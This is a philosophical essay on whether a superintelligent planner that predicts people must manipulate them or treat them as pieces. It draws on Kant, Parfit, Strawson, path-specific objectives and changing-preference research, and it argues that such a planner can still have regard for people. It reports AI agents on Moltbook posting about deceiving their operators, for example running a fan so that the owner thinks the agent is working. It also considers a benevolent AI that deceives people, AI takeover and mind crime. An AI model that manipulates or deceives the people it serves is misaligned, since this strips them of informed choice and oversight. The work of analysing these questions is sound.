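Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their accounts treat the adviser differently. On one common account, a manipulator bypasses the person's reason. All three descriptions are true and give Nadia something to think about, so in one sense none of them bypasses her reason. But they also contain the same information for anyone who can do the subtraction, so her move from 50% to 80% can't come from a better reason. If every effect that doesn't come from a reason counts as bypassing, then every doctor who describes an operation manipulates the patient. The adviser would also manipulate Nadia with any description it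 gave, so this account can't help it choose one.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is closer to trickery. On his account, a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or feelings that fall short of what he himself considers appropriate. Suppose the adviser mentions only the 90 successes because it expects Nadia to overlook the 10 failures. It manipulates her, because it is trying to give her a picture that it considers wrong. If it gives both numbers because they produce the most accurate picture, it doesn't manipulate her, even though it knows there is a 65% chance that she will consent.

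Noggle's account has the uncomfortable consequence that an adviser with bad standards could terrify Nadia without manipulating her, if it sincerely thought patients ought to be terrified of surgery. One might still say that it wronged her in another way.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation differs from other kinds of influence because it is hidden. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions without the person noticing, so they can't take the influence into account. An adviser would fit this account well if it picked the first description for its effect and didn't mention the other two, but not if it explained to Nadia how the wording tends to affect people, whatever she then decided.

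Whether the adviser has a neutral choice therefore depends on what "neutral" means. If a neutral choice must leave Nadia's odds unaffected, the adviser has none, but neither did the doctor, who just couldn't see how she was affecting them. If a neutral choice is one not made *in order to* affect Nadia's decision, knowledge doesn't rule it out, because the adviser can foresee a 65% chance of consent without choosing its words to get it.

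One test is to ask what an adviser would do if patients had responded the other way round, so that hearing about the 10 failures made them most likely to consent. An adviser seeking consent would switch to that description, while one trying to give an accurate picture would still give both numbers. In the formula for a planner's expected utility, the first adviser's choice depends on what the response function *h* predicts Nadia will decide. The second adviser's choice doesn't, though it does depend on predicting what she will understand. In step 4 of the argument, people are pieces because the planner plans *through* them, and an adviser that passes this test isn't planning through Nadia.

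### Ignoring the effect on the choice

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train an AI to pass something like this test. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily do harm there. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The proposed method removes the AI's incentive to change those beliefs, so no one has to write down which beliefs are good.

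The method starts with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. In Nadia's case, the adviser's description affects how she leans, her leaning affects whether she consents, and her consent affects the adviser's reward. The description also affects the reward directly, because the hospital values clear explanations. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrow from the AI's action to the delicate state, which here is Nadia's leaning. They calculate the reward for each action using the value the delicate state would have had if the AI had taken some default action.

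Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital gives the adviser up to 10 points for clarity and, because operations bring in money, 20 points for each consent. By default, patients get a printed leaflet, and 60% of them then consent.

| What the adviser mentions | Clarity | Chance of consent | Ordinary expected score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 successes | 6 | 80% | 6 + 16 = 22 | 6 + 12 = 18 |
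| Both numbers | 8 | 65% | 8 + 13 = 21 | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| The 10 failures | 6 | 50% | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 12 = 18 |

The adviser mentions only the successes under the ordinary score. The path-specific score gives every description the same 12 points for consent (20 times the leaflet's 60%), so the adviser picks the clearest one. It gains nothing by swaying Nadia, even though the hospital still wants operations.

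The description still affects her chance of consenting, which is now 65% instead of the leaflet's 60%. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained in this way may keep influencing the delicate state systematically, as a side effect. The method is safe only if that state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable.

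A frightened patient's choice may not be stable. If reassuring sentences score higher for clarity, an adviser that cares only about clarity will increase consent across many conversations. A well-meaning adviser might also know that a certain sentence, however clear, would make Nadia panic and cancel an operation she badly needs. If it said the sentence anyway because it had to ignore how the sentence would affect her choice, she could reasonably call it callous.

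It is also hard to decide which parts of Nadia's mind are delicate. If they include her beliefs about the operation, the adviser has no incentive to inform her, because it earns no more points if she understands the risks. If her beliefs are not delicate, the adviser can earn points by changing them, which will change her leaning too. Someone has to draw a line between what she understands and what she wants, although people's minds don't clearly separate the two.

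The calculation is also difficult because it requires knowing how Nadia would have leaned after reading the leaflet, although she heard something else. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can reveal such mixed effects only over a single step, so over a longer conversation the designers need a reliable model of how each thing affects the next. A superintelligence might well have one, but then the method for stopping it from steering people relies on the same knowledge of people that made steering a worry, and on the AI's willingness to report that knowledge honestly.

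### Preferences that the AI can change

Nadia's adviser talks to her once, but an assistant that talked to her every day for years could change what she wants. It would then be unclear whether the assistant should serve her old wishes or her new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which the AI's actions can change how a person judges outcomes.

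In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each exposure at +100. Over ten rounds, exposing him every time yields −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two rounds to work with. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement pursue something close to this objective.

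The AI could instead judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. That protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the AI has to keep showing them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, and so keeps encouraging them.

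An opinion may deserve weight even if the AI produced it, though one might discount the converted Bob's opinion for that reason. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then come to dislike the life. It seems the assistant ought to consider that dislike, even though its own influence would produce it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the numbers can make the same influence look good or bad, so the mathematics alone may not show which preferences should count.

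"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim at when people's preferences change. Each either gave the AI reasons to influence people in undesirable ways or made it so cautious that it could do nothing in many situations. The paper still finds reason for hope, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

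Even perfect predictions of how a person would respond to an AI would not settle which of her possible preferences it should follow. Suppose Nadia's assistant knows that if it encourages her to have an operation, she will have it and be glad of the encouragement, and that if it doesn't, she will refuse and be glad nobody pressed her. Farquhar and colleagues would treat her preferences as delicate and remove the assistant's incentive to change them. The assistant would then not have to choose between her possible preferences, but whatever it said would still determine which ones she ended up with.

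### Disclosure

The adviser could also show Nadia the table and tell her that patients like her consent more often after one description than after another, and that she may want to allow for this. This would remove the secrecy that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum object to, and give her a reason to distrust her first reaction and ask a friend or another doctor.

However, knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily weaken it. George Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2015 that people filling in instructions for their end-of-life medical care tended to keep the form's preselected option even when the researchers told them about the preselection. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that policy messages labelled as written by AI were about as persuasive as the same messages without the label.

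Disclosure itself also has an effect, as did the forecasts that Ruth announced to Tom. Nadia may have a 62% chance of consenting if the adviser shows her the table, and a 58% chance if it shows her the rows in reverse order. If the adviser disclosed those numbers too, it would foresee the effect of doing so. Disclosure can therefore make the adviser honest without removing its influence on her choice.

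Disclosure can let someone other than the adviser choose which numbers it gives. Nadia could tell the adviser at the start that she always wants both numbers, or patients and doctors could agree on such a rule for the whole hospital before the adviser meets any of them. Her chance of consenting would still be 65%, and the adviser would still know it. But it would give both numbers because of a rule whose reasons she can examine and reject, and it could not adjust the rule to suit each patient.

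This works only if the adviser stays out of the rule-making. A superintelligence could work out how many operations each possible rule would lead to nationwide. A committee that asked for its help with the wording would be in the same position as Nadia.

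## What it means to treat a person as a piece

Under step 4 of the argument, anyone through whom a superintelligence plans is a piece. This is harmless as a definition, but step 5 rules out love or regard for pieces, and forecasting alone doesn't justify that. For step 5 to follow, step 4 must mean that planning through people reduces them to something like chess pieces. That is a moral claim, and it is easier to test with a marriage than with a superintelligence.

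Irene has a job offer in another city and wants her husband, Paul, to agree to move. After nineteen years she knows roughly how he will respond to each way of raising it. If she lays out the salary, the schools and everything he would have to give up, he may well refuse. If she talks about the garden they could afford there, he will probably say yes.

### Kant and the test of possible consent

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" leaves room for using people in acceptable ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get dinner, and neither does anything wrong. To treat someone as a mere means is to use them without regard to their own ends or their possible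 consent.

Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way. The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill developed this remark into a test. People can consent to how someone treats them only if they know what is going on and could stop it by refusing. Lying fails the test because the victim doesn't know what is going on, and mugging fails because the victim can't stop it by refusing.

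Irene passes the test if the garden is real and Paul can still say no, but she fails if she falsely tells him that his firm is about to close. How well she can forecast his answer doesn't affect the result, because he can consent even if she was certain he would.

Paul doesn't know why his wife mentioned the garden, but using someone without telling them is not always wrong. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, some young men lost on a mountain spot a hiker who knows the way down. They follow him, staying out of sight because they are embarrassed to need his help. He has no chance to choose whether to help, yet it seems harsh to say that they wronged him. One proposal is to ask whether the person had a right to make that choice. Paul surely has a right to know about the job offer, but hardly a right to know how his wife chose her opening sentence.

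The test is also too strict in other cases. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) imagines that you ask him whether Grey is a murderer. If he tells you the truth, Grey will see from your manner that you know, and will kill you too. You can't consent to a lie while you believe it, but you would hardly complain afterwards about one that saved your life. Parfit therefore reads Kant as forbidding treatment that people could not *rationally* consent to if they knew the relevant facts. If rescuers can save either your leg or a stranger's life, you might refuse to give up the leg, but you would have good enough reason to agree, so on Parfit's reading they may save the stranger.

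This version could be dangerous if a superintelligence claimed to know better than anyone what people would have reason to accept, and so didn't ask them. Parfit saw a similar problem, since a rapist can't defend himself by saying that his victim could rationally have consented when she did not. Parfit's solution is to ask whether people could rationally have agreed to the treatment in advance, with no right to change their minds later. Before anaesthetics, patients could reasonably give surgeons that kind of permission, but few people would give it to a spouse who wanted to decide where they lived. If Irene signs a lease because she is sure Paul would have agreed, he may be right to be angry even if he loves the house.

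### The gangster who pays for his coffee

Someone who regards others as mere means may still treat them well. Parfit describes a gangster who would injure almost anyone if it benefited him. When he buys coffee, he sees the seller much as he sees a vending machine, and he pays her only because robbing her isn't worth the trouble. Parfit says that the gangster treats her merely as a means and has the wrong attitude to her, but that he does nothing wrong by paying. Parfit kept the example in *On What Matters* (2011), and in *Responses* (2017), a reply to critics, he made the same point about an egoist who rescues a drowning child in the hope of a reward.

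Whether someone regards others as mere means depends partly on what that person would have done if the facts had been different. Parfit compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever method gives the best data, however much it hurts, while the other accepts worse data to spare the animals pain. When the best method happens to be painless, both do the same thing, but only the first treats her animals merely as a means.

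Irene could mention the garden in the same words, with the same forecast in mind, whether or not she would have lied if the garden had failed. Paul can't tell from the conversation whether she would have. When treating people well is also the easiest way for an AI to achieve its goals, it is equally hard to tell whether the AI would treat them well otherwise.

It doesn't take much to avoid treating someone *merely* as a means in Parfit's sense. In the 1930s, bandits held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, and they let her choose which of her two rings to lose. Parfit says they did not treat her merely as a means, even if they acted wrongly, because they observed a moral limit. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013), a blog post, notes that he also considered a stricter principle, under which it is wrong even to come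 close to treating someone merely as a means. He meant it to cover cases in which a person counts for something, but very little.

Critics think his account is too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others. On this account, if she sincerely limits herself to what people could rationally accept, she might not be treating the patient merely as a means, even if he is begging for his life.

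### Giving weight to someone's ends

A superintelligence might care about people far more than those bandits did. When Ruth used Tom's response function to sell her bicycle, his own utility *v* dropped out of her calculation. A planner that cares about him can put it back with a weight *w*, and choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ *h*(*b* | *a*) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) + *w* × *v*(*a*, *b*)], summed over every *b* the person might do.

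With *w* = 0, this is the gangster's calculation. With *w* = 1, the planner counts the other person's gains and losses as much as its own. The response function *h* is the same in both cases.

Suppose that moving is worth 10 to Irene and −4 to Paul, who would miss his friends, and that staying is worth 0 to both.

| What Irene says | Chance that Paul agrees | Expected value, counting only herself | Expected value, counting both equally |
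|---|---|---|---|
| The whole case, including what he would give up | 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The garden | 70% | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| A false story that his firm is closing | 95% | 9.5 | 5.7 |

Irene tells the lie in both cases. Giving Paul's interests the same weight as her own doesn't change what she says, because she gains more from the move than he loses. If he stood to lose 12 instead of 4, an Irene who counted their interests equally would want him to refuse, so she would never mention the offer. She would give up something worth 10 to her for his sake, and he would never know there had been a decision to make.

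This Irene meets Parfit's standard for not treating Paul merely as a means, because she would bear a real burden for him, but her lie fails Korsgaard and O'Neill's test. A benevolent superintelligence could be in the same position if it looked after everybody's interests and deceived people whenever that served those interests.

Counting Paul's wish to decide for himself as one of his interests would not always protect him from the lie, because a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed loss. If being lied to is a loss of 5 for him, the lie scores only 0.7 in the last column, and Irene talks about the garden instead. But if moving were worth 30 to Irene, the lie would score 19.7, against 18.2 for the garden. To protect Paul reliably, she has to rule out the lie before she compares scores. She can still use everything she knows about him to choose among the honest options.

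### Managing people and arguing with them

Even if Irene never lies, she might think of Paul in a way he would resent. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture on whether determinism would make blame unreasonable, describes two attitudes people take towards one another. In the participant attitude, we respond to the goodwill or ill will others show us. If someone steps on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. Gratitude and forgiveness also belong to this attitude.

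In the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson writes that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him", and that you can only pretend to reason with him. Irene takes this attitude if she looks for the words that will get Paul to say yes, as she might look for the song that gets a toddler to sleep.

Strawson says we tend to take the objective attitude towards people with severe mental disorders and towards very young children, whose tiresome behaviour we see as a matter for training. But we can also choose to take it towards ordinary adults, to rest from the strains of involvement, to help us decide on a policy, or out of curiosity. Irene might do this quite innocently after a third argument about the move, when she thinks, "He's tired, I'll wait until Saturday." Strawson thinks the two attitudes are deeply opposed but can exist together,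 and that people can't keep up a purely objective attitude for long.

### Whether a large gap forces the objective attitude

His discussion of determinism suggests that superior knowledge does not force a planner to take the objective attitude. We see a deranged man objectively because something, such as living in a world of fantasy, prevents him from taking part in ordinary relationships. Discovering that his behaviour has causes is not the reason, since everyone's behaviour may have causes. Likewise, having Paul's response function would not be a reason to see him objectively, because he can still hear a reason and answer it, make a promise, and be hurt if Irene breaks hers. A small child can't yet do much of this, but parents start arguing with children long before the children can argue well.

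Someone might reply that the ability to take part depends on who the other party is. A mind that can foresee most of the consequences of the move could find Paul's picture of his future as unreal as Irene finds a delusion. And if the mind already knows every objection he will make, its side of the argument might seem a pretence.

The second point is more troubling, but it confuses two reasons for arguing with someone. A maths teacher may have seen every possible mistake in long division, yet she still reasons with her pupils because she wants them to see the answer for themselves. A planner can also change its mind because of an objection it foresees. If Irene knows that Paul will worry about leaving his father, she can look for a job nearer home before he says anything. She has taken his reason seriously, though she hasn't given him the chance to raise it himself.

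A large gap in ability therefore makes the objective attitude possible but not inevitable. A superintelligence may be able to keep it up for much longer than a person can. Strawson thinks we always come back from it because human beings are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships to give them up over a theory. An AI might not need company or find involvement a strain, so nothing would draw it back. Strawson adds that if we could choose whether to keep our ordinary attitudes, it would be rational to weigh what human life would gain and lose. Humans can't make that choice about themselves, but the people who design an AI might be able to make a similar one for it.

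### Whether forecasting a decision is an insult

Some philosophers think that forecasting what a person will decide can be disrespectful in itself. The idea owes much to Berislav Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), which is mainly about how people should think of their own future actions. Someone who promises to be faithful for life, or resolves to give up smoking, may know that many people fail. Marušić argues that because what she does is up to her, she should decide it rather than predict it, and that she can rationally believe she will succeed even against the evidence.

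The same thought applies to other people. Suppose Paul promises to give the new city two years, and Irene replies that men like him usually last eight months. She may have good evidence, but she has treated his promise as a symptom. Marušić and Stephen White later used Strawson's participant attitude to explain how a belief can wrong the person it is about. In an example from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, a recovering alcoholic goes to a reception and doesn't drink, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he gets home and concludes that he has relapsed. Her evidence is quite good, yet he may reasonably feel that she has wronged him just by believing it.

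Friends and spouses predict each other constantly, mostly without offence. Irene knows that Paul will order the fish. She also knows that he will sit up with a sick neighbour, and he would be hurt if she couldn't predict that. So a superintelligence would not necessarily wrong people just by predicting what they will do.

One difference is what the forecast is based on. Irene knows what Paul cares about, so she expects him to help, and he would explain his help in much the same way. The remark about men like him leaves out his reasons. If a superintelligence forecast people from brain scans or statistical patterns, its forecasts might be closer to that remark, even if they were more accurate than any spouse's.

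But the basis of the forecast can't be the whole explanation. Irene also knows that Paul is always late. That isn't a principle he lives by, but he laughs when she says so. It matters more whether she uses the forecast in place of something she owes him. She can guess that he wants the fish and still let him order. If he has made a serious promise, she may owe him some trust, and if the decision is partly his, she owes it to him to ask.

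It also helps that Paul knows Irene. He can tell when she is working up to something, and he can tease her about it. Nobody could do this with a superintelligence that understood people far better than they understood it, so the comfort we take in being predictable to a spouse may not carry over.

### What AI agents write about people

Some evidence shows how today's AI systems describe the people they work for, though it is weak evidence of an attitude. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Their archive held 1,084,831 posts and 1,111,020 comments by 103,408 agents. They searched the posts for sentences that seemed to generalise about humans and had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, classify 17,343 of them. Three students checked 280 of its classifications. The model agreed with the students' majority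 90% of the time on whether a sentence generalised about humans, and about 76% on what the generalisation was about.

The model found 10,943 generalisations. About half described humans, for example as craving attention. The other 5,248 judged their competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy, and about 73% of these judgments were negative, mostly about competence. Around 430 denied that humans are really in charge of themselves, typically with words such as "predictable" and "trapped".

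Xu and colleagues also searched for posts hostile to humans and read the results. Some described human operators as something to steer. In one, an agent claimed to run its computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner walked in, so that he would think it was working hard. Other agents replied with tricks of their own, such as pausing before an answer to make it seem more considered. Xu and colleagues call the hostile posts "a small set", but don't report how many there were or how many were about steering operators. Posts about steering operators were only one of four kinds in that set, so they must have been rare among more than a million posts.

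A post about a fan is not evidence that any fan sped up, because such posts may be stylised or written in a persona, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and the agents' human owners may have asked for a persona. People have also long joked about managing a boss or a husband, and language models learn from what people write. If an attitude depends partly on what someone would do in other circumstances, as Parfit thinks, researchers would need to change an agent's circumstances and watch what it does.

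The study provides slightly better evidence that this way of talking can spread. Of the 36 posts that called humans names such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had comments that used the same kind of label. This is only an association, because agents that already talked that way may have been more likely to reply.

### Which feature makes someone a piece

Being predictable does not make Paul a piece in any sense that should worry him, because Irene can predict him equally well whether she lies to him or gives him the whole case and waits for his answer.

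Planning around a person doesn't amount to treating him as a piece. A woman might book a late table because her friend is never on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who moves so that a stranger's body keeps the light out of her eyes, and it would be absurd to say the stranger has a complaint. Every restaurant customer also plans *through* people, relying on the cook and the waiter to get a meal, although this sounds worse than planning around them.

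Ignoring a person's ends is much closer to what is wrong with treating them as a piece. It explains what is wrong with the gangster's attitude, even on the days when he pays. But when Irene gives Paul's welfare full weight and still lies to him, she ignores only one of his ends, his interest in making up his own mind. She treats his answer as an event to bring about. A person is a piece in the morally important sense when the planner treats their decisions only as events to bring about, however kindly it treats them otherwise.

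Step 4 is therefore false as a moral claim. A superintelligence could know how everyone would respond, plan with that knowledge, and still refuse to get their agreement by means they could not knowingly accept. They would still be pieces by the argument's definition, but that is no reason to think the superintelligence could not have regard for them.

It would also have to ask people even when it expected them to refuse. If Irene raises the move only on days when she is sure Paul will say yes, his power to say no matters only when she is wrong, which she sometimes is. A planner whose forecasts were almost never wrong would give him a real say only if it asked despite expecting a no, and then accepted his answer.

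## Whether understanding people leads to caring about them

A planner needs a reason to ask for Paul's answer even when it expects him to refuse. Several writers think that understanding people well enough would provide one, because nobody can fully understand a person and stay indifferent to them. If they are right, the argument about pieces fails because the understanding in step 1 would produce the regard that step 5 rules out.

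### The case that understanding brings care

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), an army trains a boy called Ender to command a war against an alien species. Ender tells his sister that once he understands an enemy well enough to defeat him, he also loves him. He doubts that anyone can really know what another person wants and believes without loving them as they love themselves.

The philosopher David Pearce, who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, thinks a superintelligence would have to know what it is like to be someone else. *Empathetic Super-Intelligence*, a post on the blog Qualia Computing, quotes him as saying that this is as much a fact about nature as the mass of an electron. A mind that missed such facts would be ignorant, and a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant. Pearce compares such a mind to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia,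 who feel a touch on their own cheek when they see a hand touch someone else's. He thinks these people can't act with hostility towards another sentient being, and he expects a true superintelligence to feel every kind of experience the way they feel touch.

The anarchist writer William Gillis makes a different argument in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thinks a mind that does science can survive discoveries that overturn its picture of the world only if its values can change too, so it can't keep those values separate from what it learns. To understand people it would have to change itself, and he compares empathy to a virus that makes a mind's model of the world more complex and slightly alters its values. He treats this as a tendency, and says the values of much smarter minds remain an open question.

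Pearce's version is the most explicit. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would understand people completely.
2. Understanding people completely includes knowing what their experiences are like for them.
3. A mind can know this only by having those experiences itself, or something very close to them.
4. A mind that has another's suffering in this way is moved to prevent it, as it would be with its own.
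5. So a superintelligence would care about people.

Gillis doesn't need premises 3 and 4, because he thinks that modelling people changes the modeller's values whether or not the modeller shares their pain. Ender makes the strongest claim, that understanding an enemy well enough to win is enough to love them. But Mr. Assi beat Mr. Humman at chess while knowing little about him. Ender also tells his sister that in the moment when he loves his enemies, he destroys them. He later wipes out nearly the whole alien species in a battle he thinks is a training exercise, so even in the novel this kind of love doesn't protect his enemies.

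The evidence on mirror-touch synaesthesia is weaker than Pearce needs. Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward reported in 2007 that people with the condition scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy, but Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues found no heightened empathy in a 2016 study. Someone who feels another person's pain has a reason to stop feeling it, but they can do that by leaving the room instead of helping, and a nurse who felt the pain of every injection might well be worse at the job.

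### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It would have good reason to learn how people suffer, because suffering affects what they do, but it would have no reason to care about the suffering itself.

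It is at least coherent that a planner could understand people without caring about them. In the formulas for a planner's choice, learning about Tom improves the planner's forecast of what he will do (*h*) and perhaps its estimate of what is good for him (*v*), but it doesn't change the weight the planner gives to his good (*w*). If *w* is 0, even a perfect estimate of *v* makes no difference to what the planner does.

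*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents in which one component predicts the other player's behaviour from past interaction and a separate term gives weight to that player's welfare, and the prediction works without that term.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't tell us which ones companies are likely to build. A system that learns from human writing might pick up human concerns along with knowledge of humans. The formulas also assume the separation between beliefs and goals that Gillis disputes. Nobody has separated the two in a neural network, and learning about people could change what the network pursues. But Gillis still needs a reason to think the change would favour the people the network learns about. An exterminator who studies termites for years may change his mind about what counts as a nest,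 and may come to admire termites, without taking their side.

Pearce met a more practical version of the objection in the comments on a guide to decision theory on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter said he would design a paperclip maximiser by keeping the part that modelled people separate from the part that held the goal, a technique programmers call sandboxing. A simulated human could then suffer in full detail without changing the machine's goal. The commenter thought that psychopaths do something similar with their models of other people.

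### Reading emotions and being moved by them

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of empathy. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* defines cognitive empathy as the ability to infer what others think and feel, and affective empathy as being sensitive to their emotions and experiencing them vicariously. According to a common theory, psychopaths have cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, which would explain how they can both charm people and hurt them.

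Some studies fit the theory well. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies all got the top score of 14 on tests of working out what other people believe, while comparison boys averaged 13.93. The boys with psychopathic tendencies also reported feeling less for the victims of aggression. The belief tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since everyone in one group got top marks. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* used a harder task, in which prisoners judged emotions from photographs of eyes. The correlation between their scores and their overall level of psychopathy was 0.087, which is indistinguishable from zero.

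The popular picture of the psychopath as someone who reads people brilliantly but feels nothing is probably too simple. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with the affective deficit only slightly larger. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites work by Larsen and colleagues that found no consistent or replicable evidence of empathy deficits in psychopathy. But the argument requires only that some people know they are causing pain and carry on, and nobody doubts that such people exist.

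A brain-imaging experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues, reviewed in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, is harder to reconcile with Pearce's view. When most people watch someone in pain, some of the brain areas that respond to their own pain become active. This response was weaker in psychopathic offenders who simply watched, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers told them to imagine what the other person felt. *Thinking about Others' Minds* reports a similar finding by Drayton and colleagues that psychopaths can take another person's perspective on purpose but don't always do so spontaneously. Drayton and colleagues suggest that this lets psychopaths use the ability when it helps them and avoid the emotional consequences when it doesn't.

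Overlapping brain activity doesn't prove a shared feeling. But if a person can turn some of this response on to learn something and leave it off the rest of the time, a designed mind could presumably do that far more reliably. It might feel Tom's fear for a second, note what he was afraid of, and go back to feeling nothing.

Language models have shown the same uneven pattern in tests. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models did well on standard tests of cognitive empathy but scored lower than people on affective empathy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that psychologists designed these tests for humans and that researchers have adapted them only superficially. When researchers ask a model whether it gets upset if a friend cries, its answer is hard to interpret.

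Looking inside the models avoids part of that problem. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), researchers could read the category of a user's emotion from the middle layers of a small Llama model with 63.6% accuracy. The model's replies matched that emotion only partly, and the match fell most for negative emotions. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) compared safety-trained models with one whose makers had deliberately removed that training. In all of them, a simple test on the model's internal activity distinguished empathic from unempathic text almost perfectly. The paper treats this as evidence of genuine empathic reasoning. A more cautious reading is that models learn to recognise empathy however they are trained to use it.

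### The premise in dispute

Pearce concedes much of this. He told the commenter that a psychopath can often predict people better than they can predict themselves, and can know that his victims suffer. He denied only that the psychopath has their perspective as though it were his own. So he and his critics agree that a mind could predict people extremely well without caring about anyone.

Pearce and the commenter disagree about premise 4, that a mind with another's suffering inside it must be moved by that suffering. The commenter thought that a mind could hold the suffering in a sandbox and keep it from affecting its goals. Pearce's position implies that whatever stayed in the sandbox would not really be a first-person perspective. This defends premise 4 by making being moved by an experience part of what "having" it means. That definition is somewhat plausible, since a pain that nobody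 minded would be a strange sort of pain.

Premise 1 then becomes harder to defend, because if complete understanding requires being moved, a superintelligence might never have it or miss it. *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* argues, after quoting Pearce, that an AI could take over the world while modelling people only as far as it needed to predict them from their past behaviour, without ever suspecting that they were conscious. Pearce would call such a mind ignorant, but it could still learn people's response functions and plan with them. Refusing to call it a superintelligence wouldn't settle the matter, because people could build it anyway.

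Even a superintelligence of the kind Pearce describes might, out of compassion, convert humans into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. He said in the same discussion that he could not rule this out. It would be acting without asking people first, as Irene does when she lies to Paul for the good of them both.

### When the forecast is a person

A planner might predict what Tom will do by simulating him in such detail that the simulation has experiences of its own. Yudkowsky raised this problem in "Nonperson Predicates" (2008). An AI trying to understand people would consider many hypotheses about them, and some might be detailed enough to be people themselves. In that case, the AI would create and delete millions of people in the course of ordinary thinking. Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". In *Superintelligence* he imagines an AI that runs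 trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them once they yield no more useful information.

Good intentions wouldn't prevent this. Suppose Nadia's adviser wants to know how each of its three descriptions of the operation would affect her, and finds out by having the conversation with simulated Nadias and counting how many consent. If the true chance of consent is *p*, the typical error after *n* conversations is

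√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

To bring this error down to one percentage point, the adviser needs 1,600 conversations for the description that gets 80% consent, 2,275 for the one that gets 65% and 2,500 for the one that gets 50%. That is 6,375 Nadias, each worried about her knee, to help one real patient. An error of ten points would take only 64, because making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many conversations.

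Pearce's premise 3 leads to a similar difficulty even if no people are simulated. If a mind can know suffering only by experiencing it, a mind that understood every sufferer would suffer as much as all of them together. If it disliked suffering, it would then have a reason to understand them less.

Yudkowsky proposed a test that an AI could apply to a model before running it. The test may wrongly flag models that aren't people, but it must never clear a model that is a person. Designing such a test is easier than deciding exactly what a person is, since a test that cleared only very simple models would qualify. The AI could then use only the models that passed.

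How much it would lose depends on the decision. Ruth's best plan was to offer Tom a ride and then ask $140, which gave her an 85% chance of a sale. This plan beats her next-best option, worth $100, as long as the chance of a sale is above 60%, because 0.6 × $140 + 0.4 × $40 = $100. Ruth's estimate could be almost 25 points too high and the plan would still be her best, so a detailed simulation of Tom would be a waste of effort even if she could run one.

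A simpler model is enough when the best option is well ahead of the others, when the planner has seen people in similar situations, or when it can correct a mistake afterwards. Feedback control therefore has a moral advantage in one respect, since a planner that can observe Tom after each step has less need to simulate him. The planner has the most reason to simulate someone when the situation is new, the options are close, and it gets only one attempt. Centaur, the model of human choices, had trouble when it had no earlier choices by a real person to work from, and reconstructing how the person thinks might be the obvious way to make up for their absence.

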